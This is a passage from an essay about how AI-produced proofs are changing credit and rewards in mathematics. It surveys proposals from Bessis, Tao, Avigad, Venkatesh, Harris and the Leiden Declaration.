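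Bessis would like the scale to be open-ended, or to have upper levels that seem out of reach, because mathematics is inexhaustible. A scale "out of 10" suggests that mathematics will be finished at ten. The earthquake magnitude scale would be a better model, since it has no highest value. An open-ended scale would also avoid the mistake Barak warns about, of relying on machines never to build theories.

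AI companies might well accept the scale. Bessis observes that once First Proof was out, they had to compete because none could risk being outclassed, and a scale designed by respected mathematicians would put them under the same pressure. The first company to reach level 6 would surely advertise it. But the scale would then become another trophy, although Bessis proposed it to show that mathematics "isn't a trophy that is up for grabs".

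### How a new measure could fail

Tao said in a lecture at Caltech on 9 October that continuing to optimize problem-solving alone is now "actively harmful" to mathematics in the long term, according to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*. Any reward that replaces theorems, the obvious remedy, could go wrong in the same way.

A theorem was a useful signal because people without a new idea could seldom prove one. A clear expository article on a difficult subject is also fairly good evidence that its author understands the subject. If departments rewarded such articles, though, candidates who understood nothing could submit equally clear ones once models could write them on request. Definitions would also lose their value as evidence once models could propose good ones. Counting the later papers that use a candidate's definition might not help, because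 AI agents could write those papers too.

In each case the committee judges something the candidate has handed in. It can instead examine the candidate in person, as STOC's videos and the proposed blackboard talks begin to do. Bumiller reports in *Why one of the world's greatest mathematicians is on a 'war footing'* that Tao and other mathematicians want stronger oral defences for students. A machine can't answer questions at the blackboard for a candidate. But an oral examination measures what the candidate has understood, not whether they have added to what other people understand, as a researcher is supposed to do.

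If understanding is the product, the most direct way to measure it would be to test the people who receive it. For example, two mathematicians could explain the Riemann proof to separate groups of graduate students. A month later, both groups would try to solve a related problem without AI. If one group did much better, that would be good evidence that its teacher had produced more understanding.

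An AI tutor might beat both mathematicians, but the measure would still be working, because the students would understand the proof. The mathematicians would have lost, though not in the way Bessis describes, where the reward goes to machines for proofs that have taught nobody anything. Testing the audience protects against a measure that no longer tracks what people value, but no honest measure can ensure that it will keep favouring humans.

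Such tests would also be slow and expensive, and would suit some kinds of work much better than others. Only a handful of specialists can follow the early papers on a new theory, far too few for a comparison between groups. Galois would have done badly, since hardly anyone understood him in his lifetime. A department that relied on these tests alone would end up with excellent lecturers but might miss someone like him, as the old system sometimes did.

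### Four other responses

In the essay that Bessis quotes, Jeremy Avigad argues that mathematicians should "own" the technology. He says that designing benchmarks for AI researchers isn't enough, and that mathematicians must help to deploy AI and shape it to their own purposes. This strategy doesn't depend on machines being bad at anything. Mathematicians with their own system could use it to canonize old proofs or review the queue of changes to Mathlib, work that seldom gets publicity.

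The main difficulty is that companies own the best systems. Michael Harris recounts in his newsletter, Silicon Reckoner, that Avigad confronted Math Inc.'s chief executive at a meeting of DARPA, the US defence research agency, and told him the company's conduct over the sphere-packing project had been good for nobody. Jesse Han later said that the reaction had "hardened my resolve" to formalize all of mathematics.

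Some mathematicians are therefore looking for public money. Dimitris Koukoulopoulos of the University of Montreal has proposed publicly funded AI infrastructure for academic research, comparing it to CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory. On 11 October, eight institutions in China formed an alliance that aims to bring together more than 1,000 scientists to build specialised AI models for mathematics. A public laboratory would give more people access to good systems, but it would not change what anyone gets credit for, and it might only help universities compete with companies for the same theorems.

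Akshay Venkatesh's answer is to put communication at the centre of mathematics, which bears more directly on rewards. He argues that people use concepts both to think and to share their thoughts. For example, suppose two friends each live one kilometre from you and two kilometres from each other. A quick sketch shows that you must live halfway between them. The same conclusion holds for functions when mathematicians treat them as points in a space with infinitely many dimensions and define a distance between them. Someone could prove this by struggling through inequalities between integrals, but the language of distance makes it obvious because readers can use what they already know about maps.

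Mathematicians may be able to think with a concept before it is good enough to share. Venkatesh and his colleagues worked out much of a theory about objects called hyperspherical varieties before they had a definition of them. They relied on examples, some ways of making new ones, and a list of properties that every example should have. Their paper introduces the objects with five axioms. A profession that put communication first would give those axioms far more credit than the honor code does.

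Venkatesh's proposal fits Thurston's account of mathematics better than the other proposals do. But communication is at least as hard to judge as understanding, and AI is also learning to do it. A committee that wanted to reward communication would soon need a test that depends on the audience.

Other mathematicians, such as Weinreich, would reject AI-made mathematics. The Association for Human Mathematics, the organization of mathematicians opposed to AI, works through its members' pledges. Critics of this approach tend to overlook that if a group of mathematicians really did work without AI, a hard theorem by one of them would be as good a sign of a new idea as it was in 2020. The group could go on hiring and honouring its members as before. Alessandro Masullo's draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which took almost twelve years without AI, would be a great achievement in such a community.

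A pledge not to use AI is hard to enforce, because a mathematician can ask a chatbot for an idea and write up the proof alone. A pledge to ignore AI results would be even harder to keep. Many number theory papers assumed the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge's proof now covers for Dirichlet L-functions. A mathematician who rejected that proof would have to keep stating the assumption and avoid every later paper that drops it or relies on one that does. Within a few years, it might be hard to tell which results were allowed.

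Harris (2026), a number theorist at Columbia University, complains in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* that industry publicity distorts mathematics and that the media repeat it uncritically. In his Boston Review essay, he criticizes the popular argument that AI will master mathematics because it mastered Go and both are games. Writing the argument in logical symbols shows that it lacks a premise, namely that what is true of one game is true of every other. Without such a premise, the same reasoning would show that cats bark because dogs bark and both are animals.

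Harris also asks why a company should care how the primes are distributed, since computers had already confirmed the Riemann hypothesis so thoroughly that he considered this as good as a proof for any commercial purpose. He answers that companies want the attention. In The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026), he describes the laboratories as competing "to the death" and using mathematics to attract investment. That is plausible, but a company's motives don't affect whether its proof is good, and Rubinstein can learn just as much from code published for publicity.

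Harris wants mathematics to remain a "gift economy", in which people give away their ideas and have no trade secrets. The description is attractive, but it differs less from the theorem economy than it seems to, because mathematicians who gave away hard theorems received posts and prizes from the community in return. If machines can now produce such theorems in bulk, these mathematicians still need another way to earn a living.

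Refusing to use AI models is also riskier for some mathematicians than for others. Harris quotes Kevin Buzzard's opinion that any doctoral student who isn't paying 200 dollars a month for the best models is crazy. Buzzard had also heard that Harvard was giving its mathematicians free access to one of them. A professor with a permanent post can do without the models, but a student who refuses them has to compete for jobs with students who use them. Harris admits that he feels moral repugnance at using the models, and that he has questions he believes they could answer.

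### What mathematicians have asked for together

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed set of requests, addressed to individual mathematicians, professional organizations, governments and companies. It came out on 2 June, before the largest AI results. It grew out of a conference in Leiden in September 2025, where about 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers and others discussed the mechanization of mathematics. A smaller group, including Harris, then worked on the text for eight months. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration.

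Most of their requests concern disclosure or conduct. The table sets the main ones beside those of the Fields medallists and of Tao.

| Request | Made by | What it would change |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose the use of AI, credit earlier work and take responsibility for errors | Leiden group | Conduct |
| Publish results in peer-reviewed journals and books, not only in press releases | Leiden group | Conduct, since a theorem would still earn the credit |
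| Consider requiring a human description of the main argument in an AI proof | Leiden group | Rewards, since a bare proof would no longer be enough |
| Take the declaration's values into account when funding joint projects with industry | Leiden group | Rewards, but only for those projects |
| Set up public laboratories independent of industry | Leiden group | Access to AI |
| Keep sight of understanding as the purpose of mathematics | Fields medallists | Nothing directly, since they propose no rule |
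| Strengthen students' oral defences | Tao and others | Rewards, since written work alone would count for less |

The third request would change the theorem economy the most. If journals followed it, the 17 million lines that Alpöge released would not have been publishable at first, but might have been once someone had written down the central argument. That person's work would then have been necessary for the prize, rather than coming after it had been awarded.

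But much of the declaration defends the existing system. Alper and colleagues want to preserve, among other values, the practice of specific authors taking credit for results, which they say is one of the principles behind the profession's standards of merit. They also warn that AI may disturb the present incentives. They do mention understanding and clarity, but as something mathematics produces in addition to a body of results. Bessis wanted the profession to lead with understanding and to revoke the honor code.

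They also insist that credit should go only to people, never to automated systems. This makes sense for responsibility, because nobody can hold a program to account for a mistake. It is odd as a rule for rewards, because Alpöge would get all the credit for the Riemann proof, including the steps that he attributes to Claude and could not explain. Disclosure would let a committee see this, but the committee would still have to decide how much the remaining credit was worth.

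Gowers attended the Leiden workshop but did not sign the declaration, which more than 3,000 people had signed by July. He says in *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration* that his reason was not so much any concrete disagreement. He didn't sign the medallists' statement either, but he joined an independent group, hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, that aims to advise AI companies on their dealings with mathematical research. Its nine members also include the physicist Edward Witten, the American Mathematical Society's president Ravi Vakil, and Martin Hairer, who signed the medallists' statement.

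In September the group was advising OpenAI on how to coordinate the release of results from an internal model. This advice also concerns conduct, but the timing of a release can determine who gets credit. Tristan Buckmaster, who had posted related work with Alpöge hours before OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, accused the company of seizing on the problem after hearing about their research and of copying their approach. OpenAI denied having had any access to their work. If a model solves a problem that a doctoral student has worked on for three years, a few months' notice could let the student finish a thesis. The advisory group can ask for that notice even if people disagree about what mathematics is for.
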